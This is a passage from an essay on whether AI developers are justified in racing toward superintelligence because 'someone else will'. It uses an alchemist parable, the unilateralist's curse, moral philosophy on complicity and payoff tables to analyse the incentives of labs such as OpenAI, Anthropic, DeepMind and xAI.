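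In the same document Anthropic describes its commercial success as central to its mission, because success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This argument can excuse almost any amount of commercial ambition, since every sale helps a careful company stay at the front. In *Anthropic*, a page of his published notes, Andy Matuschak found the company's 2023 essay "awfully unpersuasive" for a related reason. The company never discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to go faster. Anthropic acknowledged in the essay that its work on AI might bias its view of how fast AI was progressing, but did not consider whether that work might also bias how it saw itself.

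### Musk starts a second company

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and came to see the company he had helped found as a danger. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That month he also registered a new AI company, xAI. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he wanted to offer an alternative to Google and OpenAI. His AI would seek the truth above all, and he thought it would be unlikely to wipe people out because it would find them an interesting part of the universe. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

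Signing the letter while setting up the company may not have been hypocritical, since someone who wants everyone to pause but expects that they won't might do both. But someone might also do both because he wants his rivals to stop for six months while he catches up.

### How the warnings helped

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who warned about superintelligence, themselves included, helped start the race. By their account, their institute, MIRI, introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major funder, the investor Peter Thiel, who later appeared on OpenAI's list of donors. In a February 2023 Twitter post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI and suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI.

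The books had a similar effect. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, both Musk and Altman had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which opens with the sparrows, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Anyone who warns ambitious people that a machine could take over the world also tells them that it would be extremely powerful, and some of them will conclude that they had better be the ones who build it.

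Each new AI company gave the next founder a rival to worry about. DeepMind's progress under Google alarmed Musk and Altman, who started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which they thought would be more careful. Musk then started xAI to compete with both Google and OpenAI. Each founding made it more plausible that somebody would build superintelligence regardless of what any one company did.

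It is hard to say how much the warnings mattered. Altman's post was partly a jab at a critic, so it isn't reliable as history. Hassabis had wanted to build AI for years before he met Thiel, and he might have found money elsewhere. The warnings probably brought some builders into the field early, but the commercial value of AI would have attracted many others eventually.

### Would they slow down if the others did?

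In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed the pace of AI development together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get things right, but that this would take some coordination. Amodei expected AI to outdo humans at everything sooner than Hassabis did, and said he wished Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years were right. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei said he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

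Amodei did not think his American rivals were the obstacle. In the same conversation, according to a machine-made transcript published by the World Economic Forum, he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would become a "competition between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". That claim is untested. The feared alternative has also changed over time. In 2015 it was Google, for Anthropic it was developers who cared less about safety, and by 2026 Amodei was talking mostly about China. He published a long essay the same month as the conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarizes it as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

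Hassabis went further in another Davos interview, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other large developer agreed to join it. He replied, "I think so", and according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he added that he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. He had already said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that it "may be a good thing" if component shortages slowed AI down. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives as crying out for someone to step in.

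These statements are weaker than they first sound. A "slightly slower pace" is far from a stop. Hassabis also said that trying to get AI systems to improve themselves without a human in the loop is risky, and called it something "that we're all working on". And an executive gives up nothing by supporting a pause that he does not expect to happen. Still, Amodei followed up in September 2026 with a proposal for pacing development across the industry.

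Altman has been less consistent. In February 2023 he wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. That May he proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license the most powerful systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. By the autumn of 2026, however, his company was complaining that it could not tell whether its competitors followed comparable safety standards.

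Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has mostly not made the argument. He said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and missing superintelligence when it came.

### Money, curiosity and the good it might do

A builder with motives like Zuckerberg's is not caught in the trap, because he would keep building even if every rival stopped. Most developers have several motives at once, and some of the other motives are strong.

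Money is the most obvious reason. Amodei told the Davos audience that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. In his January essay he described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as the "trap", though Quartz said the essay also read as a positioning statement for his company. Individuals can get rich too. In January 2026 Musk published lines from Brockman's private journal of their OpenAI years, including the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked the lines and that he himself had been weighing whether to accept Musk's terms for a for-profit company.

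Companies also compete for ordinary business reasons. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will", Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026. He was talking about Google losing its business to a competitor, though the remark sounds like the alchemist's excuse. An executive who uses both arguments may not always notice which one he finds persuasive.

Curiosity seems to matter a great deal to the scientists. Hassabis said at Davos that he had been working on AI for more than 20 years because he saw it as the ultimate tool for understanding the universe, something he had been "obsessed with" since childhood. Musk said in July 2025 that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it were not, he would like to be alive to see it happen. Prestige is harder to document because few people admit to seeking it, but Altman wrote that OpenAI's mission was to create the *first* general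 AI.

Many builders also expect AI to do enormous good. Amodei hopes it will help cure cancer and eradicate tropical diseases, and Hassabis wants to use it to find new sources of energy. In their view, delay means people die of diseases AI might have cured. The benefits could be very large, and this reason for building would still hold if there were no rivals.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the risk, which the builders and their critics also disagree about. Amodei said he was sceptical of "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that disaster is the most likely outcome or that nobody can prevent it. Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". Someone who believes this can reasonably build AI even without a rival. But Hassabis's condition matters as much as Anthropic's, because he kept working in a race that he thought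 might deny him the time.

### Sincere or convenient?

Three simplified builders would respond differently if their circumstances changed:

| What changes | Builder who only fears a worse rival | Builder who wants money or prestige | Builder who expects great benefits and little danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rival provably stops | Stops too | Carries on and takes the market | Carries on |
| Governments offer a rule that would stop everyone | Supports it | Resists it, unless it protects the company's lead | Resists it |
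| The danger looks greater than before | Pushes harder for a joint stop | Changes little while profits last | Slows down |

As long as the race continues, though, all three may act alike. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, as reported in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She may be right, but a sincere company could have done the same, because the argument implies that a careful developer should not fall behind. The change is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, although it does show that sincere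 belief in the argument may restrain a company very little.

Sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic probably gave up the chance to release the first hugely popular chatbot by holding Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI's ChatGPT became that chatbot in November. When OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman a year later, it offered Amodei the top job or a merger of the two companies, and he refused both. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* calls this refusal "the most expensive credibility signal Amodei could send". He certainly gave up a lot, but he already ran a fast-growing company and OpenAI was in chaos that week, so plenty of ambitious people would have refused too.

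Private messages can help too, since people have less reason to pose in them. Altman gave the "someone else will" argument in an email of May 2015, before there was any company to defend with it. But he was pitching to Musk, a very rich man known to be worried about AI, so the email is not quite a private thought. In other emails the founders planned safeguards. Altman told Musk in November 2015, in a message OpenAI has since published, that the board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

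Their commitment to openness was partly practical. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI's wording has also changed. Its founders originally wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, and by MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the company's formal mission statement had not mentioned safety since a revision in 2024. These changes prove little about what anybody believes, and OpenAI has spent money on safety since then, but they are what a sceptic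 would predict.

The most telling evidence is whether a developer asks for rules that would bind everyone, itself included, as the alchemist's sister advised. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared governments trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. At the same time, Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

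Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a similar proposal that Hassabis made in July. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to an industry-funded testing body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being sold in the United States.

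These proposals count in the executives' favour, with some reservations. Established companies can afford audits more easily than new ones, so the rules might protect their lead. Testing before release also does not stop a company from training a more powerful system and using it internally. A developer who mainly fears the race should also want limits on training, at least if rivals accept them too.

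It would help if more developers said in advance what would make them stop. OpenAI did this in its 2018 charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A developer whose only fear was that someone worse would build AGI first ought to make exactly this promise. But OpenAI left itself to judge which rivals are safety-conscious enough, and it has never found one that qualifies.

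## When is "someone else will" a good reason to go first?

Developers who say that someone worse would build superintelligence anyway rarely say how sure they are, or how much better they expect to do. Whether the argument works depends heavily on both, and the alchemist parable is simple enough to show how much.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no odds in the story, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the young man has a 10% chance of making gold and his likeliest rival has a 5% chance. Let ordinary life in the town be worth 1, death 0, and life with the King's prize V. If the young man stays home, the rival goes with probability q. If the young man goes, the rival doesn't.

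Let ordinary life be worth 1, death 0 and the prize V. If he goes, the town has a one-in-ten chance of the prize and otherwise dies, so going is worth 0.10V. If he stays, the rival goes with probability q and has a one-in-twenty chance of winning the prize. Otherwise nobody goes and ordinary life continues. Staying is therefore worth (1 − q) + 0.05qV. For prizes worth up to 10, going is better when q is above (1 − 0.10V) / (1 − 0.05V).

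| Worth of the prize, V | Going is worth | Staying is worth | He should go if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.95q | about 95% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1 − 0.90q | about 89% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 − 0.75q | about 67% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 − 0.50q | 0% |

At V = 1, the prize adds nothing to the value of being alive, so the young man's only reason to go is that he is twice as likely as his rival to succeed. He still has to be about 95% sure that the rival will go if he doesn't, because he would fail nine times in ten, which is much worse than nobody going.

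At V = 10 he should go on the slightest suspicion that someone else will, but only if he accepts what that number implies, which is that a one-in-ten chance of riches justifies a nine-in-ten chance of execution. The prize isn't trivial, since the young man says the town would never starve again and could hire the kingdom's best doctors. The washerwoman next door, who has a child, might still see it differently, and he hasn't asked her. The rival also hardly affects the decision at this point. If the prize were worth slightly more than 10, he should go even if every other alchemist had retired.

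The odds of success matter as much as the prize, so "someone else will" is the weakest justification for the people who are most afraid of what they are building. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give AI researchers "almost no chance of success". If both alchemists are sure to fail, going is worth nothing and staying is worth 1 − q, so the young man should stay unless the rival is certain to go, in which case his choice makes no difference. By contrast, an executive might give himself an 80% chance and his rival 60%. With V = 1, he should go if q is above 50%, and once V passes 1.25, he should go whatever the rival does.

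The table also leaves out the chance of winning the prize later. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is more likely to reach a wonderful future if it proceeds slowly. Suppose a town that stays at home has a 20% chance of eventually learning to make gold safely. With V = 10, survival is then worth 2.8 instead of 1, and the young man should go only if q is above about 78%, whereas before, any q above zero was enough. The King may withdraw his offer, but a cure for cancer would be just as welcome in thirty years, though it would come too late for people who died of cancer before then.

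People can also be badly wrong about q. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In the alchemist's terms, he had been wrong about whether the rival would go and how careful his own side would be.

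### If the rival goes anyway

So far we have assumed that the rival stays at home if the young man goes. In that case, joining is replacement, because he keeps a worse competitor out. But joining can also be addition, where he becomes one more competitor. Nothing in the parable indicates that the others would stay at home.

Suppose the rival will go regardless, and any failure kills the town. If the young man stays, the town has a 5% chance of survival. If he joins, both men have to succeed, so the town's chance falls to his 10% times the rival's 5%, or 0.5%. A bigger prize doesn't change the comparison, because it multiplies the value of both options equally. More skill can't make joining the better choice either, because even if he were certain to succeed, the town's chance would still be 5%.

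The truth could lie in between. If the rival is otherwise certain to go, the young man helps the town by going only if this has more than about a 47% chance of keeping the rival at home. At 47%, the two choices are about equally good, since 47% of 10% plus 53% of 0.5% is about 5%.

Joining could help even though the rival stays in the race, if only the first attempt counts. A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would end the contest. If each man is equally likely to finish first, the town's chance of survival is the average of 10% and 5%, which is 7.5%, so joining is better than leaving the clumsy rival to try alone at 5%. But this assumes that the two men work as carefully in a race as they would alone. If hurrying halves each man's chance of success, the average falls to 3.75%,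 which is worse than leaving the rival to try alone.

### Who stayed out because OpenAI went in?

Google stayed in the field after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and the existing companies all stayed when Anthropic and then xAI arrived. Two more of OpenAI's leaders have since founded companies, Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Mira Murati with Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. OpenAI's founders worried mostly about one rival in 2015, and by late 2026 there are about a dozen serious developers in the United States and China.

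The newcomers also seem to have made the older companies move faster. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories into one, but this did little to ease competition.

The case for replacement is harder to see, because someone who decided not to start a company leaves no record. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, investors might have put the same money into companies that cared less about safety. AI companies also compete for the same researchers, chips and customers, so a careful company can take some of these from a careless one even if it can't drive it out of the market. But a successful company also brings new money and people into the field.

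The answer depends partly on which danger a founder had in mind. Musk was afraid of one company controlling AI, and an extra competitor helps prevent that. If the danger is that nobody will be able to control the AI, an extra competitor is one more chance for something to go wrong. OpenAI may have made an "AGI dictatorship" less likely and a loss of control more likely.

The idea of replacement applies more naturally to someone choosing a job than to someone founding a company. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes a charity worker whose work saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the next-best candidate would take it and save perhaps nine, so by taking it she saves only one more. The charity has one vacancy, and whoever fills it keeps everyone else out. A researcher who joins an existing AI company may be in a similar position,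 although a strong researcher could also speed the company up. A founder, however, creates new vacancies rather than filling an existing one.

The evidence suggests that AI is closer to addition than replacement. No developer is known to have given up because a more careful one arrived, and many would have to have stayed out unnoticed for the chance of replacement to come near the 47% in the example. This is less certain for a company already at the front. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would probably hire most of its staff, and it is hard to guess whether that would slow anything down.

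### The most optimistic alchemist decides for everyone

Even a town of unselfish alchemists would still be at risk if any of them could go to the King without asking the rest. Suppose that going is a bad idea, and that each of ten alchemists decides independently, with a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that he should go. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes.

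Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, N people each estimate the value of some action, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability p of making an error large enough that the action looks worthwhile. The chance that at least one person acts is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people and 87% with twelve.

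The outcome in this model depends on the highest estimate. It can therefore be bad even though nobody is greedy, errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, and the average estimate may be very good. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Unlike these well-meaning people, AI companies stand to make money, so they have more reason to talk themselves into going. They also read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are correlated, and a dozen companies are probably less likely than a dozen strangers to include a reckless optimist. The most important difference is that Bostrom and colleagues assume it doesn't matter who acts, while the young man thinks it matters a lot. But his belief that he is twice as good as his rival is also an estimate. Alchemists who overrate themselves are the most likely to set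 off, so the one who turns up at the palace has probably overrated himself, much as the winner of an auction has probably overpaid.

The curse can also make "someone else will" come true. With twelve alchemists and a prize worth 5, the young man needs q to be above 67%. If each of the other eleven has a 10% chance of going by mistake, the chance that at least one goes is 69%. That is just high enough for a clear-headed alchemist to decide to go himself, provided that this would keep the others at home, but if all twelve reason this way, they all go.

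Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should first compare evidence. If they can't, each should estimate the action's value on the assumption that he is the most optimistic person in the group, and act only if it still looks good. In one version of the model, a person alone should act on any estimate above zero, but someone in a group of four should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. People can also defer to the group's decision while continuing to disagree. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments, and waited until a conference at Asilomar, in California, worked out safety guidelines the following February.

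A vote would also work, but its result would depend on who could vote. A vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired the means to act but didn't because they thought it was a bad idea, and people who would only suffer the consequences. For example, a vote among frontier developers would exclude every researcher who stayed away because of the danger, as well as the rest of the world.

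Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to this deference, which is that many people we now admire acted alone against the opinion of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had plenty of other pressures towards conformity. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes the record of people like Ellsberg as a reason to reject the advice to defer. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* makes the narrower complaint that people wrongly think the curse affects even those who allow for it.

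Institutions often make the curse harmless. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should pass it on to the next stage even if she is too optimistic, because years of trials will catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse does the most damage where there are no such safeguards, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three categories. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but none yet requires a new system to pass anything as demanding as a drug trial.

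### George and the weapons factory

The arithmetic counts only the difference the young man makes. Many people feel that this is too lenient, and that he is still responsible for a harmful act even if somebody else would have done it.

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003) discusses this excuse. He imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Most of us don't take the excuse seriously in those cases, but he thinks it is very hard to refute if acts are right or wrong because of their consequences.

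"What if everybody did that?" is a weak reply to "someone else will." Glover, borrowing an argument from the philosopher David Lyons, says the scientist can describe his action more fully as taking a weapons job that an equally able person would otherwise have taken. If everybody did that, there would be just as many weapons as before.

Glover finds arguments about side effects more promising. A scientist who refuses to do weapons research can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. His refusal also makes the research slightly less respectable. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to keep up a pretence that may spread to the rest of his life. These reasons may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, but Glover remarks that it could matter enormously if somebody like Bertrand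 Russell refused. The heads of the leading AI companies are in Russell's position, because governments, investors and rivals watch what they do.

Small acts can also set off what Glover calls a spiral, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. The founding of one AI company after another looks like a spiral. A prominent refusal might start one in the other direction, though nobody knows how large it would be.

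Bernard Williams thought that adding up consequences was the wrong way to settle such questions. In his 1973 example, which MacAskill retells, George is offered a job at a chemical weapons factory. If he refuses, a far more zealous man will take it. Williams argued that George's deep opposition to chemical weapons gives him a strong reason to refuse, even though the factory will then produce more of them. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, and that George would lose his integrity if he had to give up his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans made that useful.

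Williams accepted that it can sometimes be right to do harm yourself. In another of his examples, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one who would die anyway. Williams supposed that Jim probably should, but he disliked the idea that the answer is obvious.

A useful test from MacAskill is whether the people who might suffer would want you to go ahead. He imagines an altruistic engineer who takes a job with an oil company to give most of her pay to charity. Somebody else would have done the job and caused at least as much pollution, so nobody is worse off and some people are better off. If the possible victims understood this, they would ask her to take the job. MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing.

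The young man passes this test under replacement. If the rival will stay at home when the young man goes, but is certain to go otherwise, then the young man doubles everyone's chance of living by going, and his neighbours should want him to go. "Someone else would have done it" is then a good excuse. Williams's objection also seems weaker here than in George's case, since the young man would find it hard to tell the washerwoman that he had halved her child's chance of survival to keep his integrity. Under addition, his neighbours should want him to stay at home.

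AI developers also have less room than the people in these examples to do the job inefficiently on purpose. MacAskill's favourite case is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. George could likewise have slowed the weapons work by doing it without zeal. An AI company can do extra safety work, as Anthropic does, but if it plans to stay at the front it can't slow down much, because it has to be about as good at making AI more powerful as the competitor it fears.

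A developer might say that its own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Glover also has a story about this argument, in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for his share of it, and each bandit's share is as large as it was the week before.

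Philosophers still argue about the hardest cases of this kind. In these cases, as Kagan (2011) describes them, an act is bad when enough people do it, although it seems to make no difference whether any one person does. Nefsky argues that appealing to fairness runs into trouble once we accept that a single act makes no difference. The race to superintelligence is probably an easier case, because there are only a dozen developers and each adds substantially to the risk.

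Whether people use the excuse seems to depend on social norms. In the experiments behind *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), subjects relied on "if I don't do it, someone else will" only when no social norm marked the selfish choice as immoral. If the same is true of AI researchers, the excuse will sound convincing as long as their colleagues think building superintelligence is a respectable job. That fits Glover's view that refusing a job can do some good by changing what others find acceptable. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied the separate question of how people's judgements of blame depend on whether someone else could easily have taken a person's place.

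### Asking the elders with a packed bag

The young man barely considered his sister's idea of asking the elders for a ban before setting off. He should have given it more thought, because by his own numbers it is usually the better plan.

Suppose the rival is certain to go unless somebody stops him or the young man goes first. If the prize is worth less than 10 and the young man can ask the elders for a ban without losing time, he should ask, however small the chance that they agree. A ban would give the town its ordinary life, worth 1, and a refusal would leave him in the same position as before.

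Asking may take time, though, and in the worst case the rival always slips away while the elders are talking. Even then, with V = 1, asking is still better if the chance that they will agree is more than about 5%. With V = 5, the chance has to be above one third. With V = 10, he should not ask at all, because he thinks his own attempt is worth as much as a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for something similar from AI executives. They accept that an executive might sincerely believe his project is the least bad of many. But they think he should then say clearly that shutting down every AI project, including his own, would be better still.

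An AI company would give up more under this plan than the alchemist would, because a ban means forgoing the prize, perhaps for decades. A ban may also need nearly everyone's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse. When any one party can block a plan, the party with the lowest opinion of it decides, so a good treaty can fail because a single government misjudges it.

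Preparing to go is also much more dangerous in AI than in the parable. The young man can pack a bag without hurting anybody, although what he packs may make the elders doubt that he wants to stop alchemy. An AI company prepares by training more capable systems, which brings the danger closer and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It could stay a step behind the leaders and spend the time on safety research and security, but then it would be less likely to get there first if the elders refused.

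## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether two AI developers are in the same position as the two boat captains depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to end in disaster. The alchemist's arithmetic can't settle this because it assumes his rival will go ahead with some fixed probability, when a real rival is making the same calculation about him. A payoff table includes the choices of both sides.

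### A payoff table for two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between racing and holding back. If both hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 1. If either races, somebody builds it. With probability d the result is a disaster, and both get 0. Otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0.5. A developer that races alone always wins. If both race, they have equal chances of winning, so without a disaster each expects the average of 2 and 0.5, which is 1.25. These numbers are invented, as in the fish example.

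| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0.5(1 − d), 2(1 − d) |
| **A races** | 2(1 − d), 0.5(1 − d) | 1.25(1 − d), 1.25(1 − d) |

If B races, A gets 0.5(1 − d) by holding back and 1.25(1 − d) by racing. Both amounts are multiplied by 1 − d, the chance that no disaster happens, so racing is worth two and a half times as much as holding back whether the risk is 1% or 99%. A can't make itself safer by staying out, because a disaster caused by B's superintelligence would kill A too.

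If B holds back, d matters a great deal. A gets 1 by holding back and 2(1 − d) by racing, so racing is better only when d is below 0.5. And the two developers prefer a race to mutual restraint only when 1.25(1 − d) is more than 1, which means d below 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 1 throughout, and the other outcomes change like this:

| Chance of disaster, d | Racing alone | Racing a racer | Holding back against a racer | Game |
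|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.45 | No trap |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.88 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Assurance game |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Suicide race |

When d is below 0.2, both developers race and neither regrets it. When d is between 0.2 and 0.5, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as the boat captains, and both would be better off if neither raced.

When d is above 0.5, the table describes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, and two developers who distrust each other can end up racing although neither would want to race alone. At d = 1 racing gains nothing. If the other developer races, everyone dies either way, and if it holds back, racing means death instead of a life worth 1. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real race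 is very close to this last case.

How much confidence an assurance game requires depends on d. Let r be the probability that the other side holds back. At d = 0.6, holding back is worth r + 0.2(1 − r) and racing is worth 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r), so a developer should hold back if r is above 60%. The threshold is 77% at d = 0.55 and about 9% at d = 0.9. When d is only just high enough to make the race an assurance game, the race is nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma, while near d = 1 developers need hardly any trust to hold back.

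We can't tell which of these games developers are in just from seeing them race, because frightened players race in an assurance game too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but it isn't in their interest. She also imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the contents first. The horses may be full of soldiers, so seeing the neighbours haul one in is a poor reason to do the same.

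### When two racers are more dangerous than one

So far the chance of disaster, d, has been the same whether one developer races or both do. But a developer with no rival in the race has time to be careful, so suppose that d is 0.3 when one races and 0.8 when both do. Racing alone is then worth 1.4, compared with 1 for mutual restraint. If the other developer races, however, yielding is worth 0.35 and racing only 0.25.

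This is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side wants to race if the other yields, and to yield if the other races. There are two stable outcomes, each with one racer, and each developer prefers the one in which it races. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both drivers do this, they crash. A developer in this game would likewise gain by convincing its rival that it could not stop, for example by committing to enormous data centres, but it would be dangerous for both to try.

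The race is a game of chicken only if the second racer makes disaster much more likely. With these payoffs, the second racer must cut the chance of avoiding disaster by more than 60%, here from 70% to below 28%. In the alchemist's town, where any failure kills everyone, the young man's joining cut the chance of survival by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%. If even a lone racer is very dangerous, say with a 60% risk of disaster for one racer and 90% for two, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

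### When each side thinks it is the careful one

Developers usually think they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose each puts the chance of disaster at 0.2 if it wins the race and at 0.6 if its rival wins. Each then values racing against a developer that holds back at 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. If both race, each expects to win half the time, so it averages 1.6 for winning and 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, for losing, which gives 0.9. Each values holding back at 1 if the other also holds back and at 0.2 if the other races. Racing looks better in both cases, but each developer would prefer mutual restraint, at 1, to a race, at 0.9, so both see a prisoner's dilemma.

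If the true risk is 0.6 for both, the real game is an assurance game. Racing alone is worth 0.8 to a developer, not the 1.6 it expects, and a race is worth 0.5 to each, not 0.9. Each developer judges its rival's risk correctly but underestimates its own. Each also underrates an agreement, believing that mutual restraint would gain it 0.1 when it would gain 0.5.

Warnings about a rival's risk make things worse. If each developer believed its rival's risk was 0.9, holding back against a racer would seem worth only 0.05, while racing alone would still seem worth 1.6. It would help if each learned that its own risk is 0.6, because neither would then want to race alone. A credible outside test of a developer's own safety methods could therefore do more good than information about its rival's.

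The young alchemist, who thinks he is the best in town, may be wrong about himself in the same way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the extra motive to race that this belief creates the "saviour premium". It equals the harm a disaster would do multiplied by how much more likely a developer thinks it is than its rival to avoid one. If the harm is 20 and each side thinks its own chance of avoiding disaster is 0.4 higher than its rival's, the premium is 8. Fear of disaster then encourages racing, because the worse the disaster would be, the more important it seems to each developer to keep a rival it considers careless from winning.

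Real differences in care can also lead to a race. Suppose the two developers are right that one has a risk of 0.2 and the other 0.6. The reckless one gets 0.8 from racing alone, so it would hold back if it trusted the careful one to do the same. But the careful one gets 1.6 from racing alone, so it would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. The reckless one then races too, because racing is worth 0.6 to it and yielding only 0.4. The careful developer's incentive to race therefore leaves both with less than the 1 they would each get if both held back.

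### How good is winning, and how bad is disaster?

The boundaries at 0.2 and 0.5 depend on the value of the prize. If the winner gets V instead of 2, racing alone is worth V(1 − d), which beats mutual restraint when d is below 1 − 1/V.

| Value of winning, V | Racing suits both | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Never | d below 17% | d above 17% |
| 2 | d below 20% | 20% to 50% | d above 50% |
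| 5 | d below 64% | 64% to 80% | d above 80% |
| 10 | d below 81% | 81% to 90% | d above 90% |

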